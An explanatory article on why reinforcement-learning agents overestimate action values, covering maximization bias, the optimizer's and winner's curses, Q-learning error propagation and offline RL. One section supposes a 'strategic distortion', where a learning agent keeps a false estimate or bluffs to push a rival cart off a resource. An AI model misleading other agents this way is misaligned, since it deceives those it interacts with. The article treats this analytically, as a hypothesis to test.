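# Value overestimation in reinforcement learning and how it differs from strategically useful false belief

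## What does a value estimate claim, and when is it miscalibrated?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many such programs store forecasts of how much reward each option will bring, and they mostly take the option with the highest forecast. These forecasts tend to be too high, an error called value overestimation. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz first investigated it in 1993. The usual explanation is that the way the program computes its forecasts creates an upward statistical bias. It is also conceivable that a false forecast survives training because it changes how other agents behave in a way that brings the program more reward. Comparing the two explanations requires knowing what a value estimate forecasts and how to tell when it is wrong.

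### States, actions and returns

In a simple example, a program steers a delivery cart around a warehouse. The program is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent is in a state (here, the cart's position), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The cart starts at a fork. A left turn takes it to a nearby shelf, where it drops its parcel for a reward of 4, and the trip ends. A right turn gives no reward at first and takes the cart to a loading bay with two docks, A and B. Each dock gives a reward of 2 on half of all trips and 6 on the other half, and then the trip ends.

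The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor gamma (γ) between 0 and 1:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a right-hand trip that ends in a reward of 6 has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. One that ends in a reward of 2 has a return of 1.8.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return of taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. At the fork, turning right has an action value of 3.6, whichever dock the policy selects, and turning left has an action value of 4, so the cart should turn left. Because an action value is an average, it would take many trips to refute a forecast of 3.6, and a single trip with a return of 1.8 does not.

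### The Q-learning update

The agent does not start out with these numbers and has to estimate them. Researchers write Q(s,a) for the stored estimate and q_π(s,a) for the true value of action a in state s under policy π. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, revises one estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

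The agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The "max" term is the agent's highest value estimate for any action in s′. The update discounts this term and adds r to get the target, a new estimate of the value of taking a in s. The bracket is the prediction error, which is the target minus the old estimate. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this error that is added to the old estimate.

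Suppose the cart has had good luck at dock A and bad luck at dock B, so that its estimates stand at 5 and 3. Their average is right, and so are its estimates at the fork, which are 4 for left and 3.6 for right. Now it tries the right turn once more. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, the prediction error is 0.9, and with α = 0.5 the estimate for turning right rises to 4.05, which is higher than the 4 for turning left. From here on the cart prefers the bay, where it will collect 3.6 on average, to the shelf, where it would collect 4. The error arose because the "max" in the target selected dock A's estimate, which was too high because of luck. This is a small case of maximization bias, the upward error that comes from using the highest of several noisy estimates as the estimate of the highest true value.

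The update moved one estimate towards a target that contained another of the agent's own estimates, before the parcel had reached a dock. This is called bootstrapping. (Statisticians use the same word for an unrelated resampling method, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.) The alternative is to wait for the trip to end and use the complete return. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn from every step, but an error in one estimate can spread to others.

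The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest estimate. A Q-learning agent usually takes this action but occasionally picks one at random so that it keeps trying alternatives. The agent thus uses the same estimates to choose actions and to predict how well they will turn out. Other designs use one part, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate how good they are, and train the two together.

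### Measuring the error

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, define an overestimate as an estimate for which Q(s,a) > q_π(s,a). For Q-learning, π is the greedy policy under the agent's current estimates. The cart's estimate of 4.05 is therefore too high by 0.45.

A value estimate is judged against the return of the agent's current policy, which may be far from the best one available. If dock B actually gave a reward of only 2 and the agent, misled by its estimates, always went there, turning right would yield a return of 1.8. An estimate of 3 would then be an overestimate, even though a better policy could get 3.6 from the same turn. The correct value also changes during training, since a change in the estimates can change the greedy action and therefore the policy's return.

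We can work out q_π by hand for a warehouse with two docks, but not for a video game, so researchers record the predictions, run the policy and compare the predictions with the returns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) did this for DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table of estimates with a deep neural network and plays Atari games from the screen image. They paused training at regular intervals for an evaluation phase of 125,000 steps and averaged the network's value estimates over each phase. After training, they ran the best learned policy for several episodes and averaged the discounted return it obtained from each state it visited. If the estimates were unbiased, the curve of predictions should end at the level of those returns. In the six games they plotted, DQN's curves ended well above that level. Only the end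 of each curve can be compared fairly with the returns, because the earlier predictions were made for policies still being trained.

Nagarajan and colleagues avoid that difficulty by making the comparison afresh in every evaluation phase. They take all state-action pairs from the completed episodes and subtract the mean discounted return from the mean prediction. Their account of the details shows how many small choices sit inside a seemingly simple subtraction:

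- Training clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so they clip rewards when computing returns too. A comparison with the raw game score would be meaningless.
- Episodes stop after 30 minutes of play, or 27,000 steps. For the missing remainder they insert the network's own estimate at the cut-off, which lets a possibly inflated number into the yardstick. The damage is slight. With γ = 0.99, anything more than about 530 steps away counts for less than half a percent of its size, and in 37 of their 57 games no episode ever hit the limit.
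- The agent takes a random action once in a thousand steps, so the returns come from a nearly greedy policy. A strictly greedy agent can get stuck. In Breakout the player must press "fire" to launch a new ball, and an agent whose greedy action is anything else will wait indefinitely.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average gap, so calibration is a finer test. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) group states by predicted value and check whether the average target in each group equals the prediction. Among all states with a forecast of 10, for example, the reward plus the discounted forecast for the next state should average 10. If it averages 8, forecasts of 10 are systematically too high, regardless of the errors at other forecasts. Van der Laan and Kallus call this a minimal requirement. Two states with true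 values of 15 and 5 can share a forecast of 10 and pass the test together, although the forecast is wrong about both.

Their target contains the agent's own forecasts, so the test is less sensitive to overestimation than it looks. Suppose that in a task that never ends, every forecast is too high by the same amount c. The prediction is then too high by c and the target by γc, which leaves a mismatch of only (1 − γ)c. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 10 produces a mismatch of 0.1. For the same reason, the bound that van der Laan and Kallus prove on the true error includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this case. Researchers who can run the policy can check its forecasts more directly against returns. The calibration test is useful when they can't run it, for instance when the only data come from patients whom doctors treated under some other rule.

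### Is a value estimate a belief?

The second explanation of overestimation comes from theories of false belief, so it matters whether a value estimate is enough like a belief for those theories to apply. In some respects it clearly is. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, treat a prediction as an assertion about the world as it appears in the agent's stream of data, and as true insofar as it matches the observed return. *What's a Good Prediction?* (2020) adds that an agent can more easily determine which actions are best once it has learned the values of states. The cart's estimate of 4.05 is like a belief in both respects, since it is a false forecast and it sends the cart the wrong way.

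Kearney and Pilarski stop short of calling such predictions beliefs. Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified, true belief, and they examine justification and truth but set belief aside. Their main experiment compared two predictors of the elbow angle of a robotic arm over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. One rose and fell before the angle did, while the other only tracked the current signal, yet had the *lower* error. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to how a prediction was produced. This presumably also holds for inflated predictions, so measuring overestimation does not settle its cause.

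There are also reasons to doubt the comparison with belief. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has used the actor-critic design to interpret prediction-error signals in the brain. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* discusses his account and notes that such a system has no component that represents causal relationships. It has a point estimate of the expected reward for a behaviour, and an error signal that indicates when the estimate is inaccurate. The error signal supports the comparison, since it gives the system an internal indication that it was wrong. But the cart has only a number, whereas a person who thinks the loading bay is a good destination can usually say why and can use the thought in other plans.

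Rawat treats "learning" in this field as primarily computation, in which repeated updates from noisy samples are used to find the solution of an equation. On this view, an estimate halfway through training would resemble an early guess in a numerical routine, which nobody calls a false belief. This seems right when economists use the algorithm purely as a solver, but it is less convincing for an agent that acts on its estimates while it learns.

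Value estimates also vary in how closely they guide action. The greedy action depends only on the order of the estimates, and van Hasselt and colleagues observe that if all values were uniformly higher, the agent's preferences would stay the same. An estimate can therefore be badly false without affecting behaviour. The link is even looser in an actor-critic agent, because the actor can run without the critic after training, so the critic's errors can affect later behaviour only through what the actor has already learned. A value estimate is therefore a belief only in the thin sense that it predicts something, can be false, and guides action directly or through training. This sense is enough for the comparison with useful false belief.

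### Artifact, strategic distortion and bluff

A wrong estimate may be a training artifact, meaning an error that arises from how the agent computes the estimate, whether or not the error benefits the agent. The cart's estimate of 4.05 is a training artifact because the update alone accounts for the error, and no other agent was involved.

It may instead be a strategic distortion, a false internal estimate that training selects because it changes how other agents behave in a way that benefits its holder. Suppose the warehouse has a second cart and the shelf returns only 2. A cart that has the bay to itself still gets 3.6 on average, but if both carts drive there, they block each other and each gets 1. If the first cart estimates the bay's value at 6, it goes there every time. The second cart learns from experience that the bay returns 1 and chooses the shelf, after which the first cart averages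 3.6 per trip. The first cart has gained from its estimate, which is still false. (If the second cart's retreat had raised the return to 6, the estimate would have become true and there would be no overestimation to explain.) But the gain alone does not make the error strategic, since an artifact can benefit its holder by luck. The estimate of 6 would have to persist *because* of the gain, and Q-learning's update works against that by pulling the estimate down towards 3.6.

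An agent that bluffs misleads others through its actions while its own estimate stays accurate. A bluffing cart would estimate the bay's value correctly but would have learned to accelerate towards the bay whenever the other cart was in view, because this made the other cart turn away. Poker players do the same when they raise on a hand they know is weak.

A bluffing agent's value estimates match the returns it earns, so comparing the two distinguishes a bluff from an artifact or a strategic distortion. Artifacts and strategic distortions both leave a gap between estimate and return, possibly of the same size, and differ only in its cause, so the comparison can't tell them apart.

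## Why is the highest of several noisy estimates too high?

Dock A's estimate was 5 because the cart had been lucky there. Bad luck is as common as good luck, but the resulting errors don't cancel out over many trips because the Q-learning target uses only the highest estimate.

Suppose the cart has visited each dock once and stores the reward it got as its estimate of that dock's value. Both docks are worth 4 on average, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 6, so each is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. The four possible pairs of estimates, (2, 2), (2, 6), (6, 2) and (6, 6), are equally likely. The higher estimate is 6 in three of them and 2 in the other, so its average is (2 + 6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 5. If the cart uses the higher estimate as the value of the bay, it will predict a reward of 5 on average, although the average reward is 4.

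More trips reduce the overestimate, but slowly. After 100 trips to each dock, the average reward at a dock has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the higher of the two averages is still about 0.11 too high.

### The inequality behind the bias

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be unbiased estimates of the values of n options. Whatever numbers come up, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. This must then also hold on average:

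$$E\big[\max_i X_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i E[X_i]$$

If each option's estimate is correct on average, the average of the highest estimate is at least the value of the best option. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function and the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The average highest estimate equals the best option's value only if the best option always gets the highest estimate. Otherwise it is larger, and the difference is the maximization bias.

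An agent can overestimate by more than this difference, because it earns the value of the option it chose, which may not be the best one. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the chosen option, and called its average the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves in two steps that this average can't be negative. The chosen option is worth at most as much as the best option, and its estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. So the disappointment is at least the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero.

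Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that picking the highest estimate can be a sensible choice even when the value attached to it is too high. He considers a planner who picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations, then averages the winning estimates to value the whole plan. Averaging does not remove the error, because the winning estimates are all biased upward.

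### How large is the bias?

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all worth exactly 0. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All three estimates fall below zero only one time in eight, and the highest estimated value is 0.85 on average. This average grows in proportion to the noise, so errors ten times as large would raise it to 8.5. It also rises with the number of options, because there are more chances of an extreme error, although each additional option adds less than the one before. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook passage that gives a figure of about 2 for 30 options.

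Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, had derived a similar result for Q-learning. They were interested in agents that store their estimates in a neural network or another function approximator, which generalises from visited states to new ones and makes errors in the process. They modelled these errors as independent and uniform on an interval from −e to e. If all n actions in a state are equally good, the highest estimate is too high on average by

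$$c = e\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

To see why, rescale the interval to run from 0 to 1. The n errors are then n random points, which cut the interval into n + 1 pieces of equal average length. The highest point has one piece above it and n below, so it lies at n/(n + 1) on average. On the original scale that is −e + 2e·n/(n + 1), which simplifies to c = e(n − 1)/(n + 1). After discounting, the Q-learning target is too high by γc. With five actions and γ = 0.9, that is 0.6e in a single update.

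| Equally good options | Normal errors, standard deviation 1 | Uniform errors from −e to e | The same uniform errors, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33e | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67e | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.82e | 1.42 |

The first and last columns of figures nearly agree for two and five options, so the shape of the error distribution makes little difference when there are few options. They differ more at ten because a uniform error cannot exceed e, while a normal error has no upper limit.

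### When one option is clearly best

The bias is largest when all options are equally good. If errors are uniform between −e and e, and the best action leads the second best by more than 2e, the best action's lowest possible estimate is still above the highest possible estimate for any other. The maximum is then always that action's estimate, which is unbiased. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its upper limit in robot navigation, because many small movements lead to almost equally good positions, and closer to zero in games, because few moves are good.

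With normal errors, the bias shrinks gradually as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2006) set the true values of three options to −Δ, 0 and Δ. The expected disappointment is 0.85 at Δ = 0, 0.54 at Δ = 1 and 0.21 at Δ = 2, according to their 2007 correction, which replaced figures from a faulty simulation. The original figures for the last two were 0.22 and 0.05, which made the bias appear to shrink much faster than it does. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

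At Δ = 1 the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and is still disappointed by more than half a standard deviation. Part of the reason is that the best option wins more often when its estimate is too high, and often loses to an option with a lucky estimate when its estimate is too low. The winning estimate averages about 1.22, but the chosen option is worth about 0.68 on average, a gap of 0.54. The maximization bias is only 0.22, because it compares the winning estimate with the value of the best option, which is 1. The old figure for Δ = 1 was also 0.22, and the old figure for Δ = 2 fits the same pattern, so the faulty simulation seems to have compared the winning estimate with the best option instead of the chosen one.

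### Errors that are not independent, or not even random

Smith and Winkler's examples and Thrun and Schwartz's lemma assume that the errors in the estimates of different options are independent, but in practice they often aren't. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing an oil field that all use the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good.

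Positive correlation between the estimates reduces the bias, and negative correlation increases it. If both docks always have their good days together, the cart sees (2, 2) or (6, 6), and the higher estimate averages 4, which is correct. If one dock's good day is always the other's bad day, the cart sees a 6 every time and overestimates by 2.

Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a lower bound that does not need independence. Take a state with m actions, at least two, that all have the same true optimal value V. Suppose the errors in the m estimates sum to zero but are not all zero, and let C be the average of their squares. Then

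$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

For two actions with errors of +1 and −1, C is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and m − 1 is 1. The bound is therefore 1, which equals the error of the higher estimate.

A short proof shows why the errors need not be independent. If M is the largest error, the m distances from M down to each error are never negative, and they add up to mM because the errors add up to zero. The sum of the squares of non-negative numbers is at most the square of their sum. The squared distances add up to mM² + mC, so mM² + mC ≤ m²M², which rearranges to M² ≥ C/(m − 1). The proof uses only a fixed list of numbers and no probabilities, so it holds however the errors arose.

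Where other arguments assume independent errors, this proof assumes that the errors sum to zero, which rules out both docks having a good day together. If the errors don't sum to zero, we can subtract their average and apply the proof to what remains. The largest error then exceeds the average error by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C now measures the spread around that average. Therefore, even errors that average to zero across actions and over time push the maximum up, as long as they differ from one action to another.

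This bound falls as the number of actions grows, even though the typical bias rises, because it describes the arrangement of errors that gives the least overestimation. In that arrangement, m − 1 actions share a small overestimate and one action has a large underestimate. With ten actions and C = 1, nine errors of +1/3 and one of −3 meet the bound of 1/3 exactly. Ordinary noise rarely produces such a pattern.

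Van Hasselt and colleagues also produced the bias without any randomness. They gave ten actions the same true value in every state and approximated each action's values with a polynomial fitted to exact values at a few sampled states. They left out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action, so the ten polynomials had errors in different places. In almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. A more flexible polynomial, which passed through every sampled point, made larger errors between the points and overestimated more. An agent with perfect data and a flexible approximator can therefore still overestimate values in states it has not seen.

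### Shrinking the estimates

Since the winning estimate is too high on average, one remedy is to lower it. Smith and Winkler recommend doing so by Bayes' rule, before making the choice. The decision maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values that describes what is plausible before any estimate comes in. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the adjusted value of an option with estimate X is

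$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(X - m)$$

This pulls, or shrinks, each estimate towards the prior mean, and it shrinks noisier estimates more. Suppose the true values of three options actually come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors also have standard deviation 1. The fraction in the formula is then 1/2. The highest raw estimate averages 1.20. Its adjusted value averages 0.60, as does the true value of the chosen option, so the expected disappointment is zero.

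The overestimation disappears because adjusted values are right on average for a given set of estimates. They therefore stay right on average under any rule that chooses by looking at those estimates, including "take the highest". Raw estimates are instead right on average for a given true value, which the decision maker doesn't know.

When all estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinking them changes their values but not their order. When the noise is unequal, shrinking can also change which option ranks highest. Under the same prior, an estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error of standard deviation 1 shrinks only to 1, so the second option is the better choice.

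All this depends on the prior being right. If the decision maker wrongly assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 3, the formula shrinks the winner only to 1.08, leaving a disappointment of 0.48. If the assumed standard deviation is 0.5, the formula shrinks the winner to 0.24, and the outcome is 0.36 better than expected. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the decision maker would get these distributions. A large collection of similar past decisions can supply one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model for sets of experiments in which the width of the prior has one component shared by all experiments and another specific to each, so some results shrink more than others.

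Standard Q-learning makes no such adjustment. Double Q-learning corrects the bias without a prior by using a second set of estimates to value the chosen action.

### Optimism without a motive

People are also too optimistic about the things they choose. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that this can happen without wishful thinking, which is a common explanation. In his model, agents have different priors about which actions will succeed, and each picks the action that looks most promising to him. He is therefore more likely to pick an action whose chances he has overestimated than one he has underestimated.

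Suppose two business plans each succeed half the time. Each founder believes, independently for each plan, that the chance is either 40% or 60%, and the founders' beliefs about each plan average the correct 50%. But three quarters of the founders rate at least one plan at 60% and choose it, so the average founder gives the chosen plan a 55% chance. A founder who rates plan A at 60% and plan B at 40% also expects to do better than everyone who chose B. Van den Steen derives this second bias from the same mechanism, along with a tendency to credit success to one's own choice and blame failure on outside factors.

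His agents are rational in the sense that each reasons correctly from its own prior. Smith and Winkler's remedy does not correct their overestimation, because the agents' priors differ and so can't all be right.

*Good Choice, Bad Judgment* describes four studies in which students and managers overestimated the options they chose. As the statistical account predicts, they overestimated more when the true values were closer together, when uncertainty was greater and when there were more options. The account also predicts that people overestimate an option before they choose it, whereas overestimation caused by a desire to justify the decision should appear afterwards.

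The winner's curse in auctions is a closely related error. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote about it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average, but the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win. It may then lose money or make less profit than its expert's estimate led it to expect. The second outcome corresponds to the cart's error, although the cart compares several docks using one estimate each, while the auction compares several estimates of one tract.

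Data from real auctions are harder to interpret. Thaler cites one analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another analysis, which used different assumptions about prices and discounting, found profits. Even in the second analysis, 12 of 18 bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids.

Laboratory auctions provide cleaner evidence. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in 48 auctions. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. In a different set of auctions, Kagel and Levin found that small groups of bidders usually made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction. In theory, the larger groups should have bid more cautiously and made a profit of $4.68, but they bid more aggressively.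 Overestimating the prize did not help the winners against their rivals, because it made them pay too much.

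## How does learning turn a small error into a large one?

The bias in a single maximum is modest, at little more than one standard deviation of the noise for five equally good actions. Q-learning can still end up with estimates many times too high, because it uses each inflated estimate to compute the targets for earlier states.

### Following an error backwards

While dock A's estimate stays at 5, the cart's estimate for turning right settles at 4.5 instead of 3.6, an error of 0.9. If a corridor leads to the fork, the estimate for driving down it settles at 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, because 4.5 is the highest estimate at the fork. A cart that follows these estimates turns right and gets 3.6 from the fork, so the corridor is really worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 and the error there is 0.81. Each step back multiplies the error by γ, so a single error fades with distance.

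But the other states have noisy estimates too, and every maximum adds a bias of its own. Let each maximum add b, and let x be the error already present in the next state's estimates. The target is then too high by γ(x + b). With γ = 0.95, the error is 0.95b after one maximum, 1.85b after two and 2.71b after three. In a task that never ends, it grows until another update leaves it unchanged:

$$x = \gamma(x + b) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

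The overestimate is 19b at γ = 0.95 and 99b at γ = 0.99. It equals the discounted value of an extra reward of γb at every future step.

Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured how the discount factor affects overestimation. In a nine-square grid world with very noisy rewards, Q-learning's estimate for the starting square was 14.43 above the optimal value at γ = 0.95 and 1.25 above it at γ = 0.6. The error fell by a factor of 11.5, close to the 12.7 that the formula gives for a constant b. In a pole-balancing task with a neural network, the error was 1,459 at γ = 0.999, where the optimal value is about 181, and 3.47 at γ = 0.97. This is a 420-fold drop, while the formula gives a 31-fold drop for a constant b, so b must have shrunk as well. Lowering γ also makes the agent give less weight to later rewards, so it may not learn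 the best policy for the original task.

### The roulette experiment

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, tested Q-learning on roulette. The agent has 170 ways to bet $1. All but one lose 5.3 cents on average, and the other loses 7.9 cents. After any bet, the agent has the same options again. It can also choose to walk away, an action that ends the game and is worth $0. The discount factor was 0.95, and each trial updated all 171 actions at once.

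After 100,000 trials with a linear learning rate, where the step size α is 1/n at an action's nth update, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a polynomial rate of 1/n^0.8, the estimates were between $9.58 and $9.64. An agent that acts on either set of estimates never walks away. Betting forever has a return of about −$1.05, so the overestimate with the linear rate is about $23.70. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster on the same task and did not significantly underestimate them.

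The estimates can get so high because a single lucky spin can raise them all. Suppose a bet on one number wins in the first trial, for a profit of $35. The linear learning rate starts at 1, so the estimate for that bet becomes $35. In the second trial, the target for every bet includes 0.95 × $35 = $33.25. The rate is now 1/2, so the average estimate jumps from about zero to about $16.60.

By the end, the estimates were only four cents apart, so the highest was at most a few cents above the average. A bias of that size would sustain an error of about a dollar. Most of the $23.70 must have been left over from early trials.

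*Two-Step Q-Learning* reports a similar result for a smaller game with 38 gambles, normally distributed rewards and γ = 0.99. After 100,000 episodes, *Two-Step Q-Learning* (2024) found that Q-learning's highest estimate averaged 4.41, when the best choice is not to gamble, for a value of 0. Double Q-learning did no better there, with an average of −4.85. (This figure presumably covers only the gambles, because the option worth 0 would otherwise be the highest.)

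### Convergence in the limit

The roulette result is consistent with the proof that Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal values, because the proof puts no limit on how long convergence takes. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and rewards with finite variance. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, with step sizes that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Roulette with a linear learning rate meets all these conditions, so the estimates of $22.65 would eventually have come down.

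The time depends heavily on the learning rate. Suppose all bets are too high by the same amount and no new noise arrives. At update t, the linear rate replaces a fraction 1/t of each estimate with a target whose error is γ times as large. This multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − γ)/t, and over many updates the error shrinks roughly as

$$t^{-(1-\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.95, the exponent is −0.05, so more than half of an early error remains after 100,000 trials. To halve the remaining error, the agent needs 2²⁰ times as many trials, about 100 billion in total.

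Szepesvári had already derived this rate in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (1997). His version multiplies the exponent by the ratio of the least visited state-action pair's frequency to the most visited pair's, so convergence is even slower when an agent neglects some actions. Even-Dar and Mansour showed in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (2003) that convergence time grows exponentially in 1/(1 − γ) with a linear learning rate, but only polynomially with a polynomial one. In roulette, the polynomial rate would shrink an early error to about a tenth in 100,000 trials. It also gives more weight to later noise, which is probably why the estimates were still near $9.60.

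Other step sizes shrink early errors much faster. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) analyses the rate 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t), which avoids the exponential slowdown. Under the same simplification as before, this rate would leave 1/5,001 of an early error after 100,000 trials. The learning rate thus explains much of why the roulette error lasted, but not where it came from, since double Q-learning used the same two rates.

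Even with well-chosen step sizes, taking the maximum over actions slows learning. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, calculated how many samples Q-learning needs to bring every estimate within ε of the optimal value. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number per state-action pair grows as 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). With only one action per state, and so nothing to maximize over, it grows as 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). The difference is a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Li and colleagues constructed a task with four states and two actions in which Q-learning does need the additional samples, and they attribute this to overestimation. Some other algorithms don't need them, including ones that first estimate a model of the environment and then plan. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, say it is an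 open question whether methods without such a model can match those that use one in every regime and still use less memory.

An overestimate can therefore persist through 100,000 updates even though it loses the agent money and there is no other agent to influence, so its persistence is not evidence that training favoured it.

The proof also applies only when values are stored in a table. Thrun and Schwartz expected a neural network of fixed size to keep some error however long it trains, in which case b never reaches zero and new inflation replaces the old. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case.

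### When inflation changes behaviour

The agent kept betting because only the bets were overestimated. Walking away ends the game, so its target contains no maximum and its estimate stays at $0. If all 171 roulette estimates had been $23 too high, the agent would still have walked away, because their ranking would not have changed. More generally, bootstrapping tends to inflate the estimated values of actions that continue a task more than those of actions that end it.

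The same is true at the cart's fork, where only the right turn leads to another choice. Turning left is worth 4 and turning right 3.6, so a bias b at the docks makes turning right look better if 0.9b exceeds 0.4. The average bias of 1 after one visit to each dock is large enough, but the bias of 0.11 after 100 visits is not.

Thrun and Schwartz worked out how much error an agent can tolerate when it has to find a distant goal. Their agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it, so the correct values rise towards the goal, and the agent can reach it by always moving to a state with a higher value. Suppose every maximum along the way adds a bias of c. If γ > 1/(1 + c), states look better the farther they are from the goal, because the settled error γc/(1 − γ) exceeds the reward for reaching it. With c = 0.1, learning should fail for any γ above 0.91.

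A second condition is stricter for long paths, although it assumes just one inflated estimate. The agent has learned the correct values for a path of L steps, except at the start, where a maximum adds its bias. The correct values of the first two actions are γ^L and γ^(L−1). They stay in the right order only if

$$\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^{L} \ge \gamma c$$

When L is large, the left side is small for every γ, because a low γ makes both values almost zero and a γ near 1 makes them almost equal. The left side is largest at γ = (L − 2)/(L − 1). Even with that γ, the approximator's errors in a 60-step task with five actions must stay below 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward at the goal. The limit is 0.065 for 10 steps and 0.00055 for 1,000. If the errors can reach 0.05, a 12-step path requires a γ between 0.88 and 0.93, and no γ works for a longer path.

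These limits assume independent, uniformly distributed errors and deterministic moves. They also concern the optimal path, and an agent that misses it may find one nearly as good.

Thrun and Schwartz then trained a simulated robot with five actions to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It received +1 at the goal and −1 for a collision. They tried six function approximators and tested the robot from 20 starting positions. The best approximator, which stored past experiences and interpolated between them, learned the task at moderate discount factors but failed completely at γ = 0.98. Two of the neural networks never did better than chance. Another network's estimates were often 10 or more above their targets, although no return could exceed 1.

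The failure at high γ fits the theory. But a high γ also brings the correct values of neighbouring states closer together, so ordinary errors could put them in the wrong order even without an upward bias. The estimates above 10 are more direct evidence of overestimation.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that can act can correct some of its own errors. If it overrates an action, it tends to choose that action, get less than it expected and lower the estimate. Van Hasselt notes that this can reduce overestimation. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't correct itself this way because it learns only from a record of what some other policy did.

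Suppose the cart's log contains many trips to dock A and none to dock B. The estimate for A will be close to 4, but a neural network also produces an estimate for B by generalising from other data. If that estimate is 7, the maximum selects it and the estimate for turning right rises to 6.3. Nothing in the log can correct the estimate for B, and a million more trips to dock A might not help. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this problem extrapolation error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the mechanism as the familiar one, in which the maximum selects an error and bootstrapping spreads it, with the added difficulty that the selected action may lie outside the data. A strategic distortion can't arise this way, since a fixed log does not react to the agent's estimates.

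*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested the algorithms then available on several Atari games, using data from a single policy for each game. The algorithms performed worse than the policy that had collected their data. Those that performed best also had stable value estimates, which is consistent with extrapolation error having caused the poor performance but does not prove it.

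Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested making approximators predict low values where data are sparse. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes a similar approach and aims for estimates that put the policy's expected value below its true value. The method adds a penalty to the usual squared prediction error, which *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as

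$$\alpha\big(E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - E_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\big)$$

Here α is the strength of the penalty, not the step size. The first term is the average estimate for the actions the learned policy would take, and the second is the average estimate for the actions in the data. If the policy picks dock B, estimated at 7, and the log contains only dock A, estimated at 4, the penalty is 3α. Training reduces the penalty by lowering B's estimate and raising A's until the policy picks A, the dock in the log.

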